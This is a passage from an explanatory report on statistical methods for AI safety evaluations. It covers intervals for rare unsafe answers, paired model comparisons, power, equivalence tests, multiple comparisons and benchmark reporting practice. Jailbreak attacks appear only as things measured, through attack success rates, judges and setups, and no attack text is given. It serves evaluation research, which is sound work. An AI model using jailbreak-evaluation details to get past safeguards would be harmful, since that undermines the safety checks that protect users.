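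Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects the variability of scores on a maths benchmark that generates many variants from each template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignored the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

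Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%. It stayed below 95% because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. On a programming benchmark, intervals from resampling contained the true score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two software projects, and never when they all came from one. Qiu got better coverage by estimating $\rho$ from other data and widening the ordinary intervals to match. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for single attempts on the maths benchmark. Coverage was only 76% with ten templates for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the statistic closest to an any-of-K rate.

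These were tests of ability, and refusals may be more or less alike within a template than the results of those tests. Even so, a jailbreak study that applies five templates to 100 requests each should not present its 500 prompts as 500 independent tests, because its results could change a lot with five other templates.

### Intervals for rates near zero

The usual 95% confidence interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation fails in tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model gives no unsafe answers to 100 prompts, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

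In their simulations, the true rate was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. That figure is an average over all rates, and the shortfall is much larger for some rates near zero, which are common in safety evaluations. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 prompts will find no unsafe answers and give a useless interval of 0% to 0%, so the normal interval will contain the true rate only 63% of the time.

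Two older methods avoid this. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate $r$ for which the measured rate $\hat r$ would be within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that $r$ itself implies. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses the exact probability of each count instead of a bell curve. It excludes a possible rate only if, at that rate, there would be less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low.

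| Unsafe answers | Normal interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 of 90 | −0.4% to 7.0% | 1.1% to 9.3% | 0.7% to 9.4% |

The last row is a real result from *PresenceBench* (2026), in which human raters found that Claude failed a minimum safety standard in 3 of 90 cases (3.3%). The study also reports the exact interval, which shows that the true rate could be almost three times as high.

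Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely before the test. They consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary, but it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Wilson does so on average, though with 100 prompts it contains the true rate only 84% of the time when that rate is just below 0.18%. In the other 16% of cases, at least one unsafe answer turns up and the interval starts above the true rate, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The upper limit usually matters most when deciding whether a model is safe enough, and Wilson and Clopper–Pearson give nearly the same upper limit.

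The choice between the normal and Wilson intervals hardly matters for larger counts. For 30 unsafe answers out of 200, the normal interval is 10.1% to 19.9% and the Wilson interval is 10.7% to 20.6%.

Both methods assume independent results, so an evaluator who collected ten responses per prompt should not enter 2,000 as the number of trials. Correcting for clustering doesn't solve the problem of zero counts. If none of the responses is unsafe, every resample will also have none, so the interval will again be 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors gave poor coverage in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters reached the intended coverage.

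### What a test with no unsafe answers shows

When there are no unsafe answers at all, a simple calculation gives an upper limit. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of $n$ safe responses in a row is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. If 300 independent trials produce no failures, the true rate is probably below about 1%, since a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. (This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is closer to $3.7/n$, or 1.2%.)

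The rule is well established in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and says that drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In a safety evaluation, readers should ask how many unsafe answers the judge misses, because the limit doubles if it misses half of them.

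*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public collections of harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the upper limit on its true rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of passing a test of that size. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes at least 2,995 prompts, and the largest collection in the study has 2,100.

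Repeated runs weaken the conclusion about new prompts. The table shows three ways to get 300 safe responses.

| Design | What the limit describes | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, one response each | Average rate on similar prompts | 1.0% |
| 30 prompts, ten responses each | Average rate on similar prompts | 9.5% |
| One prompt, 300 responses | Compliance probability of that prompt | 1.0% |

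The second limit is much higher because a model might always comply with some prompts and never with others. In that case, ten responses to a prompt would provide no more information than one. For the average over the same 30 prompts, the limit is still 1.0%.

A few safe responses to a prompt are weak evidence that a model will reliably respond safely to it. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of its prompt-model pairs had no failures in three responses. By the same calculation, a prompt with three safe responses could have a compliance probability as high as 63%. Most of these prompts were probably much safer than that, because the failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. For the least safe model, about 32% of responses failed, yet roughly two thirds of prompts had no failures. If every prompt had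 carried the same risk, only about one third would have had none.

### What "±" can mean

Results tables often give a rate as "15% ± 1.1" without explaining the second number. It could be any of these, here calculated for ten runs of the 200-prompt example:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across runs | How far one run's rate typically is from the average | ±1.1 points |
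| Standard error, same prompts | Typical error of the ten-run average on these prompts | ±0.35 points |
| 95% confidence interval, same prompts | 1.96 times the previous row | ±0.7 points |
| Half the range | Half the gap between the highest and lowest run | about ±1.7 points |
| Standard error, new prompts | Typical error of the average for similar prompts | ±2.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval, new prompts | 1.96 times the previous row | ±4.5 points |

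The largest value is about 13 times the smallest, so an unlabelled "±" can make the same result look very precise or quite uncertain. With more runs, the standard deviation settles near a fixed value, the standard error for the same prompts keeps shrinking, and the range tends to grow. In this example, the gap between the highest and lowest run would average 1.9 points with three runs and 3.4 with ten, so ranges from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

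Even a correctly labelled standard deviation can mislead readers about how precise a result is. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) state in the captions of *The Tokens Strike Back* that they report the mean and one standard deviation across three seeds. They tested Dream-Instruct, a model that fills in and revises text in several passes instead of writing it in order, on 100 HarmBench requests. Under one jailbreak method, the attack success rate was 51.7% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The only whole-number results that fit are 51, 52 and 52 successes. For new prompts of the same kind, the standard error is about 5 points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 42% to 61%. A reader who saw only the reported standard deviation might conclude that the true rate is almost certainly between 50% and 53%.

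The standard deviation is a rough estimate because it comes from only three runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.8 points. Wang describes a much better method, which is to estimate the variance of the responses to each prompt, average these variances, and divide by the number of prompts. Wang gives the example of five runs of 100 questions that a model answers correctly half the time. Estimating the variance from the five totals gives a typical error of about 70% of the true variance, compared with about 3% for the question-by-question method. Evaluators who keep the verdict on every response therefore need only a few runs to measure the variation between runs.

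Those who do use the run totals should allow for how few there are. For five runs, *The Safety Operator* (2026) multiplies its standard errors by 2.776, the value from Student's t-distribution, instead of by 1.96. It also states that its intervals test robustness to random decoding, not to the choice of prompts. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, similarly states that its "±" is a standard deviation over three seeds within one simulated world, and that it did not measure variation between worlds. Under the conference checklist printed with that paper, authors should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

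### Does a score settle after ten runs?

In the rerun study by Gautam and colleagues, scores from one run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points, and scores from nine runs by 0.9. These figures were calculated from random subsets of the ten runs and apply to the score on one scenario rather than the average over all eight. Most of the improvement came within the first five runs. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs are enough, because scores by then are stable to within about one point and the models they compare differ by 5 to 20 points.

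Because each subset is part of the ten-run score, the fall is weaker evidence than it seems. If runs vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap between the average of $k$ runs and the average of all ten has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{10}}$$

This is $0.95\sigma$ for one run and $0.105\sigma$ for nine, a ninefold fall. Dividing 8.3 by nine gives about 0.9. The fall would be ninefold however much the runs varied. Gautam and colleagues also tested Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, and one of its measures also fell about ninefold, from 0.38 to 0.04 on a ten-point scale.

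The single-run figure is the more informative one, and it implies that a ten-run score for one scenario would typically be about 2.8 points from the score over a very large number of runs, not 0.9. The average over all eight scenarios would be steadier, with a typical error of about 1 point if the scenarios vary independently. Ten runs therefore seem to be enough for comparing overall scores on these eight scenarios, as Gautam and colleagues claim. It is less clear that ten runs are enough for comparing models on one scenario, and no number of runs would show how the models would do on other scenarios. The researchers limit their claims to the fixed set.

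### The minimum for a results table

Miller suggests that every table include the number of questions, the number of clusters if there are any, and the standard error in parentheses beside the score. A safety evaluation with repeated responses needs to report a little more. The right-hand column shows how an evaluator might fill in each item for the 200-prompt example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
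| Model and date | Exact version name, tested 1–3 December 2026 |
| Prompts and clusters | 200 prompts, each from a different source |
| Responses per prompt | 10, each with a different seed |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95, at most 1,000 new tokens |
| Judge | Name, version and settings; one verdict per response; partial answers count as unsafe |
| Measure | Single-response rate |
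| Count and rate | 300 of 2,000 responses unsafe, 15.0% |
| Error for these prompts | Standard error 0.35 points |
| Error for similar prompts | Standard error 2.3 points; 95% interval 10.5% to 19.5%, clustered by prompt |

An evaluator with only one response per prompt would leave out the error for these prompts, since it cannot be estimated from a single run. For a rate near zero, the count is essential because readers can use it to calculate a Wilson or exact interval. Wang also encourages benchmark maintainers to release the result for every question, ideally with several responses to each. Readers could then calculate whichever error they need.

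## How can a reader tell a real difference from noise in a results table?

Suppose a results table shows that model A gave unsafe responses to 30 of 200 harmful requests and model B to 20, with one response per request. B looks safer by 5 percentage points. To judge whether the gap would persist on similar requests, a reader also needs to know how many of the 200 requests both models failed on, which the totals do not show.

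### Thirty unsafe responses against twenty

A reader who has only the totals can treat them as results from two separate sets of prompts. The standard error of the gap then combines the standard errors of the two rates:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 11.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

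But both models answered the same prompts, and some prompts are riskier than others for almost any model. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by looking at the two verdicts on each prompt. Here are two of the ways in which the totals could be 30 and 20:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models unsafe | 17 | 5 |
| Only A unsafe | 13 | 25 |
| Only B unsafe | 3 | 15 |
| Both safe | 167 | 155 |
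| Standard error of the gap, paired | 2.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Exact McNemar test | p = 0.02 | p = 0.15 |

McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which describes the exact version of the test, explains that the other prompts carry no information about which model is better. If the models were equally safe, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. In case 1, the chance that 16 tosses give 3 or fewer heads is 1.06%. Doubling this, because the imbalance could have favoured either model, gives a p-value of 0.02, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally safe. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

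The overlap could also be larger or smaller than in those two cases. If all 20 of B's failures were also failures for A, the split would be 10 to 0 and the p-value 0.002. With no overlap, the split would be 30 to 20 and the p-value 0.20. The printed totals are the same in every case, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the gap is significant.

A quick approximation is that the gap should exceed twice the square root of the number of disagreements. That is 8 prompts in case 1 and about 13 in case 2, and the gap is 10. The standard error in the table comes from a similar formula, where $b$ and $c$ are the two kinds of disagreement and $n$ is the number of prompts:

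$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Pairing can make a large difference in real safety data. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared two versions of each of 100 attack prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, one kind of attack succeeded 52 times in the first version and 28 times in the second. An unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.0004, but the exact McNemar test, which uses the pairing, gave 0.000003. Readers can work out from the totals and the McNemar p-value that 26 prompts succeeded only in the first version and 2 only in the second, because no other split fits both.

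When a table has only totals, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the paired standard error of the gap is close to the standard error of one model's own rate. Model A's standard error is 2.5 points, so by this rule the 5-point gap would be borderline significant. The rule comes from tests of ability, such as programming and mathematics, and may not hold for refusals. Miller would rather authors report the paired standard error for each comparison, along with the correlation between the two models' scores. In the example, the correlation is 0.65 in case 1 and 0.09 in case 2.

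### Several runs per prompt

McNemar's test needs one verdict per prompt for each model. If there are ten verdicts per prompt for each model, the evaluator can calculate each model's share of unsafe responses on each prompt and subtract B's share from A's. The standard deviation of the 200 differences divided by $\sqrt{200}$ is the standard error of the gap. Resampling whole prompts, with both models' responses kept together, gives nearly the same standard error.

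How much the extra runs help depends on where the gap comes from. The next table compares two invented pairs of models. In each pair, one model has an expected rate of 15% and the other has an expected rate of 10%.

- In the first pair, 50 prompts are borderline. A complies with each of them 60% of the time and B 40%. Both models always refuse the rest.
- In the second pair, A always complies with 10 prompts that B always refuses. Both models always comply with another 10, comply half the time with 20, and refuse the rest.

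| Standard error of the gap, for similar prompts | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 2.5 points | 1.0 points |
| Second pair | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Either pair, if all responses were independent | 3.3 points | 1.0 points |

In the earlier 200-prompt example, repeated runs did little to make a single model's rate more precise, because most of the error came from the choice of prompts. Pairing two models' results on each prompt removes much of that error, so sampling accounts for a larger share of what remains. Wang found that sampling noise usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models would typically have to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant with unpaired single answers, but only by 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

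Treating all the responses from ten runs as independent, as in the last row, happens to give about the right answer for the first pair, but it makes the second comparison look much more precise than it is.

### What a small test can miss

The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one exists. Evaluators often aim for 80%. The smallest gap that a test would detect that often is

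$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

The first number is how far from zero an estimate must be to be significant. The second is included because an estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap 20% of the time.

With 200 prompts, the smallest detectable gap is 5.5 points in case 1 and 8.8 points in case 2. Detecting a true gap of 5 points 80% of the time would take about 240 prompts at case 1's rate of disagreement and about 620 at case 2's. Under different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

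Rare failures need even larger tests. Kaplan (2026) calculates in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent responses from each model. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. If the true gap were 5 points in a test like case 2, the measured gap would be significant in only about a third of repetitions. In those repetitions it would always be more than 6 points, because a smaller gap would not be significant. A reader who sees only significant results from small tests will therefore tend to see exaggerated ones. In a preliminary run with few questions, Kaplan found that training a model on harmful medical advice reduced its score on one trait by about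 18 points. Kaplan chose to study that trait further because the drop was large, and on newly written questions it was 12 points.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equally safe

In case 2, the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 11.2 points. The models might be equally safe, or B might be 11 points safer. An evaluator who wants to show that two models are about equally safe needs a different test.

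An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that the evaluator would consider unimportant. *Multiple testing* (2026) describes the usual method, two one-sided tests. One test checks whether the data rule out a gap at or above the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out an equally large gap in the opposite direction. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can call the models equivalent within that margin. In practice, the evaluator checks that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

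Two models with identical totals can still fail this test. Suppose each gives 20 unsafe responses to 200 prompts, with 8 prompts on which only the first fails and 8 on which only the second does. The gap is zero, but the 90% interval is ±3.3 points, so the test rules out a difference of 5 points but not one of 3.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of them stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh's main example compares two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 maths problems. Their scores were only 0.58 points apart, but their results differed on 17.66% of the problems. The number of items needed to show equivalence within a margin $m$ depends on this rate of disagreement, $d$:

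$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + z)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Singh calculates that 80% power requires 2,730 items, using a margin of 2 points, $z = 0.84$ and a true difference of zero. This is too low, because the estimate can fall outside the margin on either side, so $z = 0.84$ gives only a 60% chance of passing. An 80% chance requires $z = 1.28$, which raises the number to about 3,800. Either way, 1,000 problems were too few to support a claim of equivalence.

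A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. Before the experiment, Gringras registered a margin of ±2 points within which scores would count as equivalent. One scaffold lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant because the study had about 60,000 scored responses. The result also passed the equivalence test, so the effect was probably real but negligible by the study's own standard.

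A finding about the average across models may not hold for each model. With another scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a test of sycophancy, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher on the same items. A table that reported only the average of these two models would have shown an increase of 1 point.

Passing a margin chosen after the results are in is weaker evidence of equivalence, because anyone can find a margin wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each result would pass, but describes it as a limit on the size of the effect instead of claiming equivalence. When the limit is too wide to be useful, the paper calls the result inconclusive.

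### Forty-five pairs and the luckiest seed

A table of ten models allows 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten models were equally safe, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce an average of 2.25 significant differences per table, and about 63% of such tables would contain at least one. A reader who notices the largest gap and tests only that one has in effect made all 45 comparisons.

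The Holm correction allows for this. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/45, or 0.0011, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. If case 1 came from a table of ten models, its p-value of 0.02 would fail the Holm correction unless nearly all the other pairs had passed. It would pass Benjamini–Hochberg if at least 18 of the 45 p-values were 0.02 or lower.

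Chandrahas applied the Holm correction to published scores for nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight score gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Each of the three would have been significant if tested alone, with a p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03. These gaps may still be real, because Chandrahas had only total scores and so had to use an unpaired test. Chandrahas notes that a paired test could increase the number of significant gaps but not reduce it.

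Safety papers differ in whether they correct for multiple comparisons. *ObjexMT* (2025) tested how well six models identify the aim of a jailbreak conversation, and applied the Holm correction to all 15 comparisons. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) compared refusals across six models without a correction, on the grounds that it was describing patterns, not testing hypotheses. Omitting the correction is reasonable if readers treat the p-values as leads for further testing.

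Choosing the best of several runs causes the same problem, but it is harder to spot because the table shows only the best run. In the earlier 200-prompt example, the unsafe rate had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs. Suppose a developer runs its model ten times, reports the lowest rate, and compares it with a single run of an equally safe rival. The developer's model will look 1.7 points safer on average, and will have the lower rate about ten times in eleven, ignoring ties.

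*Phantom Gains* (2026) retrained a model on its own majority answers using three seeds, and accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The average change is almost zero, but someone who reported only the first seed would have announced an improvement. In machine learning more generally, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that reporting the best of ten seeds instead of the average inflated results on 92% of datasets. For one type of model, the inflation more than doubled when the best result was picked from 100 seeds instead of 5.

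Noise is worst on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on sets of 30 and 40 questions. The upper figures are probably ranges rather than standard deviations, because the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed about 9 points if the answers to 30 questions are independent. A standard deviation of 9 points is still enough to reorder closely matched models.

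Averaging all the runs removes the bias. Developers who have to choose between options, such as several safety instructions, can do so on one set of prompts and report the score on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a version of this that splits the test questions repeatedly, so that the result doesn't depend on a single split. In their experiments, reporting the winner's original score could overstate its performance and could change which system looked best.

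### Comparing a model with itself

A direct way to measure noise is to test the same model twice and compare the results as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise.

Kaplan's study, published in October 2026, compared two samples from each of 40 combinations of model and settings. It aimed to detect drift, a change in a model's behaviour after further training. One set of 30 questions, each with six paraphrases, tested whether a model would decline chances to expand its own resources or access. Kaplan calculated 95% intervals for the differences by resampling whole questions. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. The interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected on average from a correct 95% interval when there is no real difference. Ten exclusions would have meant that the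 intervals were too narrow.

A repeat run of the same model should vary everything else that differs between the rows of a table. Kaplan ran an unmodified model on different servers and found that its score varied by up to 3 points. Two samples from the same server would miss that variation, so an evaluator who tests one model in March and another in June should also retest the first model in June. Even then, a gap near zero between the two runs doesn't show that the judge is fair, because a consistent bias cancels out when a model is compared with itself.

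Two runs can produce similar totals even when many individual verdicts change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the same 18 flawed problems twice. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of them. If another model had disagreed with Opus 5 on 7 problems, that difference would have been no larger than the one between Opus 5's own two runs.

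A rerun can also help an evaluator decide whether to add runs or prompts to a comparison. In the first invented pair of models, a rerun of A would change about 24 verdicts, almost as many as the 26 on which A and B would disagree. Most of the noise comes from sampling, so more runs would help. In the second pair, a rerun of A would change about 10 verdicts, about half as many as the 20 on which A and B would disagree, so adding prompts would help more than adding runs.

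### When the setup makes the difference

Significance tests and reruns measure chance, so a gap can be statistically significant, appear in every rerun, and still come from how the evaluators ran the test. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated jailbreak method on Llama 3.1 8B with the same 100 harmful requests, changing small implementation details each time. They describe every version as a genuine attempt that a researcher might make.

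| Change from the reference version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Different template for formatting the conversation | 85% |
| Standard filter for invalid text | 78% |
| Wider range of characters allowed | 73% |
| Model stored with 8 bits per parameter | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The first five range from 71% to 85%, and some of that spread is probably chance. If five identical setups were each tested on a different set of 100 prompts, the highest and lowest rates would typically differ by about 10 points, though using the same prompts for all five should reduce this gap. The drop to 47% is far too large to be chance. In another experiment, a formatting error in the attack code lowered the success rate against a Llama 2 model from 91% to 63%, so a developer who used the faulty code would have made its model look safer than it was.

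The usual confidence interval covers only the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes in 150 prompts, which has a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%. That range doesn't account for differences in setup such as the template, so two papers may report intervals that don't overlap only because they used different templates.

The scoring method can matter just as much. Beyer and colleagues re-examined Guan and colleagues' 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimating the counts from a published chart. An automated judge rated o1's responses as safe on 274 of 313 harmful requests and Claude's on 247 (p = 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's as safe (p = 0.38). On harmless requests, o1 led by 232 to 222 out of 250 (p = 0.12).

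These tests were unpaired, so the last two results are less conclusive than they look. For the harmless requests, the paired p-value could be from 0.002 to 0.18, depending on how many requests both models refused. Beyer and colleagues add that the original paper's conclusions remain well supported, because it also used larger internal test sets.

Gringras found that question format had effects of a similar size. Changing otherwise identical questions from multiple-choice to open-ended moved the average score by about 5 to 20 points on four of the five benchmarks tested. Scoring may explain part of this, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras also rescored responses with a keyword rule for refusals, and found that using it would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

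Beyer and colleagues also present the case against their own position. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so requiring large test sets would slow research and exclude teams with little money. They argue that a small test is enough when the effect is large, and cite a study that showed very high attack success rates with only 50 prompts.

Small tests can detect large differences. An unpaired test with 50 prompts would detect a gap of about 28 points 80% of the time, even when the rates are close to 50% and the noise is greatest. That is enough to show that an attack raises the success rate from 5% to 95%, but not to rank two attacks at 85% and 90%. Even a 28-point gap can come from a faulty setup rather than a real difference between models.

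### Questions to put to a published table

1. Did every model get the same prompts, number of tries, decoding settings and judge? If not, the gap may come from the setup, and no p-value can rule that out.
2. Do the unsafe counts differ by at least six? With one response per prompt, a smaller gap can never be significant in the exact McNemar test, because even a split of 5 to 0 gives a p-value of 0.06.
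3. On how many prompts did only one of the models fail? If the authors have released their results for each prompt, readers can run the test themselves. If there are only totals, readers can calculate the p-value for the most and least possible overlap. When one is below 0.05 and the other above, the table cannot settle the matter.
4. Does each row show an average over runs, or one run that someone chose?
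5. How many comparisons could the authors have highlighted? Multiplying the p-value by that number is a quick and slightly strict correction.
6. How much does a model's score change when the same team tests it again on another day or server?
7. If the authors report no difference, how large a gap could they have missed? An interval from −1 to 1 point is good evidence that two models are similar, while one from −10 to 10 says very little.
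8. Is the gap large enough to affect a decision? With enough prompts, even a difference of a fraction of a point will be significant.

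## What do benchmark builders, AI companies and public institutes do in practice?

Readers can check a safety result only if its publishers say how they got it. The two benchmarks used in much jailbreak research use greedy decoding, with one response to each attack prompt. Practice in recent papers ranges from running five seeds with a significance test to reporting no error bars. AI companies often change their tests from one model to the next.

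### How greedy decoding became the default

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a set of 510 harmful requests and tested 18 attack methods and 33 models with the same procedure, to make jailbreak results comparable. It assumed greedy decoding for two reasons unrelated to the settings people use: earlier studies had done so, and the choice was meant "to improve evaluation efficiency".

*HarmBench* fixed the response limit at 512 tokens because earlier studies had let models generate different numbers of tokens. This alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge searched for set phrases. *JailbreakBench* (2024), published two months later, used a different limit and a different judge.

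| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510, of which 400 are text only | 100, plus 100 harmless ones |
| Decoding | Greedy | Greedy |
| Longest response | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Judge | Llama 2 13B, trained for the task; a separate program detects copied text | Llama-3-70B with written instructions |

A response that gives 150 tokens of warnings and then helps could count as safe on one benchmark and unsafe on the other. The results of two papers may therefore not be comparable even if both report greedy decoding.

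The efficiency argument is weak for the slowest attacks. One method in *HarmBench* needs 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model. If a response takes 20 seconds, producing each prompt takes as long as sampling 60 responses. With the mix of compliance probabilities in the earlier 200-prompt example, it would then be most efficient to sample about four responses per prompt.

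Greedy decoding also doesn't make a jailbreak test repeatable from start to finish. In one *JailbreakBench* method, a second language model writes the attack prompts and samples at temperature 1, so running the method again would produce different prompts. *JailbreakBench* therefore archives the prompts, responses and verdicts so that others can repeat the last step or give the same responses to a new judge.

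They also report how many queries each method made to the tested model. On GPT-4, one method succeeded on 34% of requests with an average of 51 queries, and another succeeded on 78% with about 1,000. Neither figure is a single-response rate, even though GPT-4 gave only one response to each attack prompt. The second method may be better, but it also made about 20 times as many queries.

A benchmark can disclose a lot with little effort, as *JailbreakBench* did for its choice of judge. It compared six judges with the majority label of three experts on 300 responses. Its percentages imply that 110 of the responses were harmful and 190 were not.

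| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Llama-3-70B made 28 errors and GPT-4 made 29. Since their accuracy was nearly equal, the team chose Llama-3-70B because anyone can download it, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time. *HarmBench*'s judge did worse here than the other two models, largely because it labelled many harmless XSTest examples as harmful.

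*JailbreakBench* reports success rates of 0% for several combinations of method and model, which would be almost impossible if its judge, Llama-3-70B, mislabelled 11.6% of all safe responses. The judge must mislabel ordinary refusals far less often than it mislabelled the 300 test responses, so the published error rates are not a sound basis for correcting a published success rate.

### What recent papers report

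Papers from 2026 follow no common practice. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of its procedure. The researchers developed a training method to reduce over-refusal and repeated the training with five seeds on each of three models. To compare their method with the strongest rival, they resampled the seeds, then the prompts within each seed, 10,000 times, keeping the two methods' results on each prompt paired. They applied the Holm correction across five benchmarks.

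This separates large differences from trivial ones. Gemma-7B answered 92.2% of XSTest's harmless requests with the new method and 78.8% with the rival method, a statistically significant difference. For Llama-2-7B on another benchmark, the figures were 95.7% and 95.6%, which did not differ significantly.

But the five seeds change only the training, because the models decode greedily throughout. The test therefore shows whether the method would work again if someone retrained the model, not how often people who sample from the model would get a refusal. Resampling from only five seeds also makes the variance between training runs look, on average, a fifth smaller than it is.

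Chen and colleagues tested significance only for over-refusal. For the two safety benchmarks, they reported averages and standard deviations because, they said, they wanted to show that safety had not suffered, rather than that it had improved. That claim also needs a statistical test, in this case an equivalence test with a stated margin.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Their paper, *Safety for Whom?*, reports the evaluation settings: temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, up to 16,384 new tokens, and judges at temperature zero. It also states that the evaluation code produces no confidence intervals.

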